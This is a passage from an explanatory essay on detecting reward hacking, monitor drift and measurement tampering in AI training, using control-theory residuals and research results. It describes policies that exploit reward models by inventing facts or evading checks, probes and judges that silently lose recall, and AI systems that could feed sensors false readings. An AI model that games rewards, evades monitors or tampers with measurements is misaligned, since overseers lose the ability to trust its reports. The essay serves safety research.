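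Some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of monitoring changes the probability of such an action if it happens instantly and its rate doesn't depend on the monitoring. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, but in practice it means that a system needs a delay or a confirmation step between the attempt and the action, or must prevent the agent from taking the action at all.

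Developers can log an AI agent's proposed actions by recording its tool calls before a filter blocks them. The three-way theorem applies to a real agent only by analogy, because it assumes linear risk levels, a fixed direction of misbehaviour, and a controller that doesn't affect what the agent attempts. A learned agent may break this last assumption if blocked requests reduce its reward during training. It could then stop making the requests that the filter blocks and pursue the same result through requests that the filter allows.

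## Can a residual show that a reward model no longer measures what is wanted?

An agent that learns to get round a filter can earn more reward without behaving better, so someone has to check the reward itself. If we treat the reward model as a sensor, its reading for an answer is

score = quality + error,

and its residual is the score minus an independent measurement of the same answer's quality.

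No equation predicts the quality of the next answer the way one predicted the tank's level, so the redundancy must come from a second measurement of quality, such as an answer key, a panel of raters or a stronger judge. Without that second measurement, developers can't compute a residual for the reward model's error, no matter how many of its scores they collect.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the same difference with the opposite sign and call it the proxy gap. They point out that a reward model compresses many aspects of quality into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. A monitor that reads only the scores can't distinguish them. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training shifts a policy towards answers with higher scores and lower true quality.

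### Why training finds the errors

Training a policy on a reward model is a form of feedback. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes weight updates as the slowest of several feedback loops in a generative model. By analogy with the tank, the policy is the plant, the training algorithm is the controller and the reward model is the sensor. A monitor that watches the score therefore uses the same data as the controller. The tank's controller held the reading at a target, which hid the sensor's bias but did not increase it. Training instead pushes the score as high as possible, so it favours answers that the reward model scores much too high.

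Suppose quality and error vary independently between answers to the same prompt, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is then right on average for ordinary answers. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.5, of which half is quality and half, about 1.8, is error.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy gradually instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use a first-order approximation for this. After one small update, the average of any feature f of the answers changes by about

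η Cov(f, score),

where η is the step size and the covariance compares answers to the same prompt. If we take the error itself as the feature, its covariance with the score is 1 in the example. The covariance of quality is also 1, so at first the two rise equally fast. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt has a covariance of zero, so training does not increase it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As longer training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score used in training kept growing. The curves changed smoothly enough with the size of the reward model used in training that the researchers could predict the peak gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao et al. found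 no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

### How large the gap becomes

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the measurement with newer open models. They trained two policies of one to two billion parameters for 600 steps, each on two reward models with three random seeds. They used the average score from two larger reward models as the gold score.

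By the end, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the gold score. Quality levelled off but did not collapse. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later gain in reward was error. The researchers attribute the plateau to a standard penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

The two reward models had different errors, and the policies trained on them learned those errors. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. Policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of probes. The other reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence. The two policies trained on it left 67 and 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

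Both reward models also overrated answers that agreed with a user's mistake. They scored these answers about the same as others, although the gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The residual was large, but the policies became barely more likely to agree with mistakes. This fits the covariance formula, because agreeing did not raise the reward model's score. A large residual therefore shows that the reward model is making an error, but doesn't show whether training will make that error more common.

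*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used an answer key as an independent check. The researchers compared all 25,600 training samples with the key and logged the results, but gave them no weight in the reward. They had calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and then frozen it. The gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for 100 steps, compared with −0.09 to −0.13 for a judge with the same underlying network but an ordinary readout.

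A steady negative gap does little harm by itself, because the training method compares answers to the same prompt and a shared error cancels. But a small exploit can go unnoticed when the average is steady. If 2 per cent of the answers began to score 0.9 too high, the average would rise by only 0.018, which is within the reported range. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts is more informative. In a separate run on hard problems, this share stayed at 9 to 10 per cent throughout, but the average gap was positive, since the judge's mean probability that an answer was correct was 0.28 and only 17 per cent were correct. All these results come from one small policy, trained on mathematics with a single random seed.

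A run of 100 steps may also be too short. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for a known irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, to a language model judge's score. They tracked the gap between the scores with and without the bonus. The policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and after step 100 in four of those six. The gap measures only the planted bias, because the judge's own errors appear in both scores and cancel.

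Other detectors received only the task instructions, the answers and the total scores. A language model agent that compared early and late answers located the start of the exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The agent still relied on a second measurement, its own judgement of which new habits were shortcuts. All six runs contained an exploited bias, so these results cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

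### Changed preferences or an exploited error

All these experiments kept the standard of quality fixed, but in practice people's preferences can change. The gap between the reward model's scores and people's current ratings widens both when preferences change and when the reward model is exploited, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

Suppose the reward model gave answers from before training an average score of 6, and people also rated them 6 on average. It gives the trained policy's answers an average of 9, but people now rate these 6. The table uses invented numbers to show how two more sets of ratings would distinguish the possible causes of this gap.

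| | New answers, rated today | Old answers, rated again today | New answers, rated by the old standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ratings if preferences changed | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Ratings if the policy exploits a fixed error | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The most useful extra measurement is a new set of human ratings for a saved sample of old answers. Training can't have altered these answers, so a lasting change in their ratings must come from the raters. If the old ratings still hold while the new answers fall short, exploitation is the likelier cause. Developers can confirm this if someone can still apply the old standard, such as raters who follow the original instructions. The gaps in the last two columns then form a fault signature, which is (1, 0) for changed preferences, (0, 1) for exploitation and (1, 1) for both.

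This scheme follows from the theory of fault isolation, and none of the experiments above tests it. It depends on comparable raters, since a new panel with different tastes would look like a change in preferences. The old answers may also lack the feature that people have changed their minds about. The two faults can also be connected. For example, if a policy's invented references make readers distrust all references, the old answers lose points too.

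### Distance from familiar answers

Independent ratings are expensive, so researchers have looked for warning signs that don't require them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far a policy's answers have moved in the reward model's internal space. Their reward model, InfoRM, turns each answer into a compact code. Its training favours codes that keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The researchers collect the codes of answers from before reinforcement learning and compute their mean μ and covariance Σ. For a later answer with code c, the squared distance is

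D² = (c − μ)′Σ⁻¹(c − μ).

This is a chi-square statistic with a frozen baseline. If the original codes are roughly Gaussian, fewer than 1 per cent of them should exceed a known threshold. The method flags every later answer above that threshold and uses the share flagged as its alarm signal.

The researchers tested four language models on 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were far from the original answers, while the trained policy's normal answers stayed close to them. When a policy was trained with a standard reward model, the share of outliers was low at first and then rose sharply.

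However, the residual D² measures how unfamiliar an answer is by comparing it with the average of old answers. It does not measure quality, and whether unfamiliar answers are also bad depends on the code. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's internal space did not reliably indicate hacking. GPT-4's labels are also only a partial check, because they were based on known patterns such as excessive caution and repetition.

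A distance test can miss an error that was common from the start. The policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* already invented facts in 83 and 95 per cent of probes before reinforcement learning, so the test would probably have given those inventions small distances. If the reward model represents a true detail and an invented one identically, the distance can't separate them, because the score and the distance are both computed from that representation. A change in people's preferences doesn't change D², because the formula uses no current ratings. The test could also raise a false alarm on an excellent answer of a new kind.

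Counting outliers also discards evidence of small shifts. Suppose the code were a single number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moved the code of every answer to 1.5. Each answer would have a D² of 2.25, below the threshold of 6.6, so the method would flag none of them.

Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. In a test of Llama2-7B on a set of harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those from training with a standard reward model in 65.8 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the standard model's answers in 6.4 per cent. But the penalty trains the policy to keep the distance small, so a low share of outliers is no longer independent evidence of good behaviour.

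*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) examines what the policy has learned about the reward. In coding tasks with exploitable tests, the researchers measured how well the policy could judge whether a solution was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about differences between the two. This measure predicted when the policy would start to cheat and how severely, even while cheating was still rare. It can give an earlier warning than the gap, but it measures the policy's ability to exploit errors, not the size of the errors.

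### Forecasting the effect of an edit

Developers who discover an error often edit the reward model, and they can use the covariance formula to forecast how the policy will respond. They sample about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. The forecast change in a feature is proportional to the feature's covariance with the change in score. If four answers contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 references, and the edit lowers their scores by 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the covariance is −0.625, so references should become rarer.

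Wang, Zhang and colleagues finalised their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. They had edited the reward models to change how strongly they favoured headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They excluded two edits that made many answers reach the length limit. For the other edits, the method made 20 forecasts that had the same direction for every starting policy, and all 20 were right. It explained 82 per cent of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. For three real upgrades of the reward model, it explained 66 per cent.

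These forecasts predict how the policy will respond to a known change, much as the tank's equation predicts the effect of a command, so any difference between the forecast and the actual response is a residual for the training process. For example, after edits that made headings less rewarding, the response at step 200 was two to three times the forecast. The forecasts can't detect an error in the reward model, because they don't use any measurement of quality.

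The same formula can forecast the gap between score and quality, but only if a gold score is available to compute that gap. The rank correlation between the forecast and observed order of the edits was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The observed ranking of the edits had reversed during training, while the three real upgrades kept their order. A developer who compared these edits in short runs would therefore have chosen badly.

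### What a held-out evaluation can miss

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training data, but the trained policy's answers may be unlike any in the test. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) discusses a definition under which a reward can correlate with true quality on one policy's behaviour and still differ from it by any amount in states that policy never visits.

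The two reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8 per cent, yet one led to invented facts and the other to unanswered questions. Miao and colleagues got a similar result with Llama2-7B. A standard reward model and InfoRM scored 73.6 and 73.7 per cent on held-out comparisons of helpfulness, but on prompts from the same dataset, GPT-4 preferred the answers of the policy trained with InfoRM in 58.5 per cent of cases and those of the policy trained with the standard model in 13.9 per cent.

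Testing the trained policy's own answers is better, but the evaluator may share the reward model's bias. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as judge, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that this judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits.

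The test questions must also provoke the fault. The prompts used to train the policies that invented facts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions, so the researchers wrote separate questions about things that do not exist. The sample must be large enough too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500. It also reports a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

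A measurement can also stop being independent if developers use it in training. Wang, Du and colleagues checked some training answers against the gold score and penalised large gaps. Checking a random 20 per cent raised the policy's win rate against its starting version from 66.6 to 71.4 per cent, according to separate judges. Checking 2 per cent with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2 per cent.

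They also checked only the answers on which one reward model's score exceeded another's by at least a set threshold. Slightly more answers than expected then fell just below that threshold. The excess was 3.6 percentage points larger than with random checks, but this difference could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the policy was learning to keep the residual just small enough to avoid a check, which it could not do when the checks were random.

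## How can drift in the monitor itself be found?

Random checks on a reward model are only as reliable as the judge that makes them, and the judge can drift too, as can activation probes and safety filters. Faults in these monitors are easy to overlook because a monitor that has stopped working often looks the same as a working one that has detected nothing.

### What a quiet monitor means

A monitor's alarm rate, the share of all cases it flags, depends on its recall (the share of real problems it flags), its false alarm rate and how common harm is, so the alarm rate alone can't show which of the three has changed. Suppose 2 per cent of the requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a filter flags 89 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 2.76 per cent of all requests. If its recall falls to 48 per cent, it flags 1.94 per cent. But it would also flag 1.94 per cent if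 it worked as well as before and only 1.07 per cent of requests were harmful.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a safety classifier counts the harmful requests it misses as passed traffic, so they don't change the number of blocked requests. Auditing only the blocked requests would reveal false alarms but no misses. Misses can be found by auditing passed requests, but this is slow because few of them are harmful. In the example, 1,000 passed requests would contain about 2 harmful ones at the higher recall and about 11 at the lower.

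Cases with known answers test a monitor more directly, as test signals do for a plant. If a developer submits 100 requests known to be harmful, the share that the filter flags estimates its recall, regardless of how common harmful requests are in the rest of the traffic.

A monitor can miss problems for a reason as simple as a short output limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that three reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each when their output was limited to 16 tokens. If the surrounding software treated a missing score as "no alarm", such a monitor would never raise an alarm from the day it was deployed. Testing it on a single input that is known to warrant an alarm would reveal the fault.

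### A probe that lost nearly half its recall

A gradual decline in a monitor's ability to detect problems is harder to notice. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured one such decline during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on programming problems for 400 steps, with 256 answers per step. They deliberately left a loophole in the task that let an answer replace the function that tested it and earn the full reward without solving the problem. They could always run the original tests, so they knew which answers were reward hacks.

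An activation probe trained on examples of deception in other tasks scored each answer between 0 and 1. Training then penalized any answer whose score passed a threshold. The researchers tried several thresholds, with ten random seeds for each setting. A lower threshold catches more reward hacks but raises more false alarms.

In one run with a low threshold, the model never began to reward hack. The probe wrongly flagged about 60 per cent of answers at the start and almost none by the end, so it seemed to have become more accurate on the training answers. The researchers then used a saved set of answers, from earlier runs in which the model had learned to reward hack, to compare the probe before and after the run. Its recall on the hacks in this set had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent.

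Nothing in the model's visible behaviour indicated this loss. The change was in its internal representations, which the researchers tracked with a quantity called representation drift:

drift = probe score with the trained model's activations − probe score with the original model's activations.

Both scores are for the same text, so any difference between them comes from the change in the model. This difference is a residual with a frozen reference. By step 400 it averaged −0.2, about half the level typical of runs with both reward hacking and drift. Wong and colleagues recommend tracking it throughout training, whatever the outputs look like.

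Other runs support this advice. The researchers also trained a probe on answers from the programming task itself, using three earlier runs. When they repeated training with the same three seeds, the average drift was 0.0, but with seven new seeds it was −0.32. The probe suppressed reward hacking in both groups, so a developer who checked only for reward hacking could have missed the difference.

The fall in recall comes from a single run of one small model, so it shows that such a loss can happen but not how often. The size of the loss depends on how many reward hacks score just above the threshold, so it can't be determined from the average drift alone. Tracking drift needs no labels and can give an early warning, but measuring the loss of recall requires known reward hacks.

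Known cases have to resemble the faults that actually occur. In another of the study's tasks, writing short biographies, a probe had a recall of 68 per cent on labelled answers but only about 30 per cent on the reward hacks that emerged during training.

### How many known cases a test needs

Suppose a probe's recall was 89 per cent when it was installed. The developer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each test and wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a fall in recall.

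A developer can detect a fall in the probe's detection rate to 48 per cent by testing it on eleven known reward hacks. The developer raises an alarm if the probe misses four or more. A healthy probe misses that many in 2.6 per cent of tests, and the drifted one in 91 per cent.

A fall to 85 per cent is much harder to notice. If p is the old recall and q the new one, the number of cases required is about

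n = [(1.645√(p(1 − p)) + 1.28√(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]².

With p = 0.89 and q = 0.85, this gives about 590. The healthy probe would miss about 65 of these and the drifted one about 88, so the developer would raise an alarm at 78 misses.

This calculation treats the original 89 per cent as exact. If it is an estimate from an earlier test of the same size, both tests need more cases. The developer could also submit known cases continuously and apply the CUSUM rule to the misses. At the rate used here, one false alarm per 10,000 known cases, the delay law then gives the expected number of cases before an alarm.

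| Fall in recall | Single test, old recall known exactly | Each of two tests, old recall estimated | Continuous testing with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% to 48% | 11 | 20 | 18 |
| 89% to 85% | 590 | 1,210 | 1,240 |

Reusing the same saved cases can reduce these numbers, because the developer can see which results changed. Suppose 4 per cent of the cases go from caught to missed and none go the other way. With 200 saved cases, there is a 90 per cent chance of at least five such changes. If changes in either direction were equally likely, five changes would all go from caught to missed only one time in 32. But this method finds only drift that affects the saved cases.

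These numbers include only harmful cases. If 2 per cent of requests are harmful, someone would have to label about 29,500 random requests to find 590 harmful ones. Writing known cases or saving them from past incidents usually takes less work.

### Whether more monitors help

A developer might instead run several monitors and average their scores. If every monitor's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error variance of the average, as a share of one monitor's, is

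ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Averaging several monitors reduces only the errors that differ between them. The errors they share remain, just as the bias of a single transducer appears on every display it feeds. If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten monitors leaves 37 per cent of one monitor's error variance. Averaging a hundred leaves 30.7 per cent, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 30 per cent.

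*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the reciprocal of this formula to express a panel of language model judges as an equivalent number of independent ones. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation cannot raise the number above 3.3. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8 per cent.

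Larger panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 models amounted to about two.

Shared mistakes matter even more when a judge evaluates a model that makes the same ones. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. They had also given the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's true accuracy. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated how similar each model was to each judge, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies alone.

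Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41 per cent and the Llama model's was 51 per cent.

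Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that their mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern across 349 models.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judge configurations had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. The paper recommends measuring both accuracy and shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

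The evidence that judges favour similar models is more mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges gave extra support to their own model family in all four families tested. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study in which only about half of previously reported cases of self-preference survived a stricter test. It also describes a study of questions with checkable answers, where strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly warranted because those answers were right. Neither result implies that the judges' errors are independent.

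### When both monitors miss the same case

Low correlation is not enough if the monitors are inaccurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error. If both have error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Comparing two monitors cannot reveal the harmful requests that both miss. If each monitor misses 11 per cent of harmful requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same 4.1 per cent. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this share to 3.2 per cent, while halving each monitor's miss rate instead lowers it to 1.9 per cent. If both monitors drift to a recall of 48 per cent and the correlation stays at 0.3, the share rises to about 35 per cent.

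In a test of 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of activation probe. But the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. They present statements in pairs of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, because each has accepted the false one. The check gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared errors. It misses every case in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, and a model that has learned to be consistent may make almost all its errors this way.

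A monitor that played no part in training can also lose accuracy. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, training used penalties from one language model judge, whose accuracy fell by 43 per cent. When three other judges evaluated the same runs, their accuracy had fallen by 30 to 34 per cent. Agreement among these judges would therefore have been weak evidence that the original one still worked.

### What an added monitor has to contribute

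*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each monitor by the pairs of cases it can tell apart. In this theory, a new monitor adds information if and only if it separates at least one pair that no existing monitor can tell apart.

Suppose a code monitor can tell correct Python programs from faulty ones but can't distinguish between Fortran programs. A second monitor with the same abilities adds nothing, but one that is poor at Python and can tell correct Fortran programs from faulty ones does add something, because it makes a distinction the first can't. This resembles the rank test for faults, in which a new column increases the rank only if it isn't a linear combination of the others.

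The condition is proved for monitors that always give the same response to the same case. With noisy monitors, even a duplicate can help if its noise is independent, because averaging reduces noise. But averaging can't separate cases that none of the monitors distinguishes.

How the developer combines the monitors also matters. In a majority vote, nine monitors that pass a faulty Fortran program outvote the one that flags it. Raising an alarm whenever any monitor does would preserve the warning, but it would also add together most of their false alarms.

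To test whether a candidate monitor would be a useful addition, a developer can collect known failures that every existing monitor missed, then measure how many the candidate flags and how often it also flags similar harmless cases. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* gives an example of a useful addition. An attack made one classifier score 49 inputs as safe, but a different classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of them.

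### A checker for every checker

Each of these methods needs a further judge, panel or set of labels, which may also be wrong. Mahran argues that certifying an evaluator's limits would take a sharper evaluator, which would have the same problem, so the regress has "no privileged end point". Asking the monitor about its own condition doesn't help, because it will give the same report for any two cases it can't tell apart. A high confidence score therefore can't rule out a blind spot.

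Physical sensors have the same problem, as the workshop's faulty calibration of the Lion Air sensor showed. Engineers compare the instrument on a schedule with a reference that is easier to trust, such as a known weight for a set of scales, instead of trying to complete the chain of checks. Some references for AI monitors need no judge. In the programming task, running the original tests shows whether an answer is a reward hack. Similarly, a developer who plants a bug in a program already knows it is there.

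The error rate of the reference labels must be smaller than the change they are meant to reveal. Suppose 5 per cent of the cases labelled "harmful" in a new test set are actually harmless, and the filter correctly passes 90 per cent of these. If the filter's true recall is still 89 per cent, its measured recall will be about 85 per cent. Faulty labels alone would then produce a drop similar to the smaller fall in the table.

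A schedule also takes work to maintain. Suppose a filter handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 200 are harmful, and the developer adds 20 known cases a day. If each case takes ten minutes to write and check, that is three hours and twenty minutes of work a day. The table's continuous test then detects the fall to 48 per cent after about a day, during which the filter misses about 80 more harmful requests than it used to. The test takes about two months to detect the fall to 85 per cent, which adds only 8 misses a day but about 500 in total before the alarm. Doubling the number of known cases roughly halves the delay and doubles the work.

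Sandoval and Topcu reduce the number of labels needed by collecting most of them only after an alarm. Small probes use a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. A CUSUM rule tracks these estimates separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. After an alarm, the developer labels fresh cases and retrains the probes. The developer accepts the update only if recall and the rate of wrongly blocked requests on held-out cases stay within set tolerances of their values before the drift. If no update passes within the label budget, the developer has to fine-tune the classifier.

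The researchers tested this on Llama-Guard-3, an open-weight safety classifier, by gradually increasing the share of requests from categories of harm that were absent from the probes' training data. In one experiment, the method raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up about 11.5 per cent of the traffic. In a separate test, updating the probes restored the required performance within the label budget in 79 of 100 cases.

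The reference was another language model, GPT-5-Nano. Its agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on the other (1 is perfect agreement). The alarm can also fail, because a change that doesn't affect the probes' estimates may go undetected. An audit triggered only by the alarm would then never start, so a developer who uses this method still needs to run some known cases on a fixed schedule.

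## Can a monitor tell a good outcome from a corrupted measurement?

Tests with known answers work because someone outside the system can establish the truth, for instance by planting the bug. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, studies cases where nobody can do this because an AI system may have altered every measurement of what it did.

The standard example, from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), is a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and a world model predicts what they will show. Suppose a planner looks for actions that lead the model to predict that the cameras will still show a diamond. It could guard the diamond or feed the cameras a false picture. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* calls the second option sensor tampering and warns that a planner may choose it if it is easier.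 Better cameras make tampering harder but not impossible, so such a system could work well for a long time and then fail suddenly.

### Two causes with the same readings

The tank with two level sensors can reproduce the problem. Suppose an agent adds an extra 1 to the tank at every step without logging it, like the attacker who tampered with the pump, and can hide the resulting rise of 10 from either sensor or both. The table shows where the values settle when the logged command is 0. As before, r1 compares the two sensors, r2 compares the second sensor with the tank model, and r3 compares the first sensor with the tank model.

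| What happened | True level | y1 | y2 | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra flow, sensors untouched | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra flow, sensor 1 altered | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra flow, both sensors altered | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent alters only sensor 1, the signature is (1, 1, 0), which normally indicates a bias in sensor 2. An engineer would therefore replace the only accurate sensor. If the agent alters both sensors, the monitor receives the same data as it would from a healthy tank.

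Isolability usually means being able to tell two faults apart, but here the monitor must tell a corrupted measurement from a good outcome. As with two faults that produce the same data, no method can separate them using the readings and commands alone, so the monitor needs other data.

### Looking for an unusual mechanism

ARC proposes to get the other data from inside the world model. The argument begins with a trusted set of cases in which the cameras showed the diamond and nobody had tampered with them. In these cases the model predicts that millions of pixels will form a diamond, that the views from different cameras will fit together, and that the object will stay the same over time. Something in the network's weights must produce this very specific pattern.

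Suppose researchers could find the explanation, for instance that the model represents light reflecting from an undisturbed arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the diamond in the predicted video. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two video frames, the picture stays the same, but the robber has disturbed the atoms. If someone feeds the cameras a false picture, the light no longer comes from the diamond. In both cases the usual explanation fails, and the monitor raises an alarm.

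ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing, which can also occur on an ordinary input. Let f(x) be a property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts a diamond. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of the deviation

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation of f in the trusted set. By analogy, the unexplained part is a residual, and the trusted mechanisms take the place of the plant model.

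A world model of the tank might calculate the true level and the alteration to each sensor's reading, then add them. It would add 0 and 0 for the healthy tank, and 10 and −10 for complete tampering. The predicted reading is 0 in both cases, but a monitor that could read the two internal numbers could distinguish them. If the network had learned to predict the sum without calculating its parts, the monitor would not have those numbers to read.

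An unusual mechanism can also be harmless. If a new type of guard robot saves the diamond in a way that never occurred in the trusted set, the usual explanation may fail too, and the monitor would raise a false alarm.

### Whether the mechanisms can be told apart

There may be no practical way to tell which of two different mechanisms produced a result. ARC's closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Primes pass for every choice of a. Most other numbers fail for most choices, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every choice.

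The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes this test because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who asked an AI for a prime with some rare additional property, and had only this test to check the answer, might receive a Carmichael number instead.

The Rabin–Miller test avoids this error by checking intermediate results. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so the square of 67 also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. ARC similarly hopes to use a network's internal calculations to distinguish cases that look the same in its output. But there is no obvious way to derive the stronger test automatically from the Fermat test, and mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a stronger one. Training might likewise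 produce a good predictor without producing a way to distinguish the mechanisms behind its predictions.

ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient test could not tell apart. But the essay gives only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. Such a claim would cover every kind of computation, and counterexamples are hard to search for without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". If no efficient test exists, neither interpretability tools nor training a model to answer honestly can supply one.

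The essay also considers three responses to that possibility:

- **Make tampering harder than the task.** Developers could install many redundant sensors and try to defeat them in advance, with help from other AI systems. ARC worries that safety would then depend on defence remaining easier than attack.
- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** A system could then corrupt the sensors only by searching for a way to do so. The part that proposes actions might reveal this search even if the predictor doesn't.
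- **Rely on what the AI knows.** Researchers would define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, build a detector for those cases, and check that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to work.

### The tampering benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran early experiments to test these ideas in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets in which each case has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. In the trusted part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted part, the measurements are sometimes all positive when the true answer is negative. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones without training on any true labels from the untrusted part. The researchers constructed the fakes themselves instead of training an AI to tamper.

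In the simplest dataset, each case is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. The program then measures the vault's maximum shine and hardness, and checks whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has left an equally hard rock in the vault and overwritten the other two measurements.

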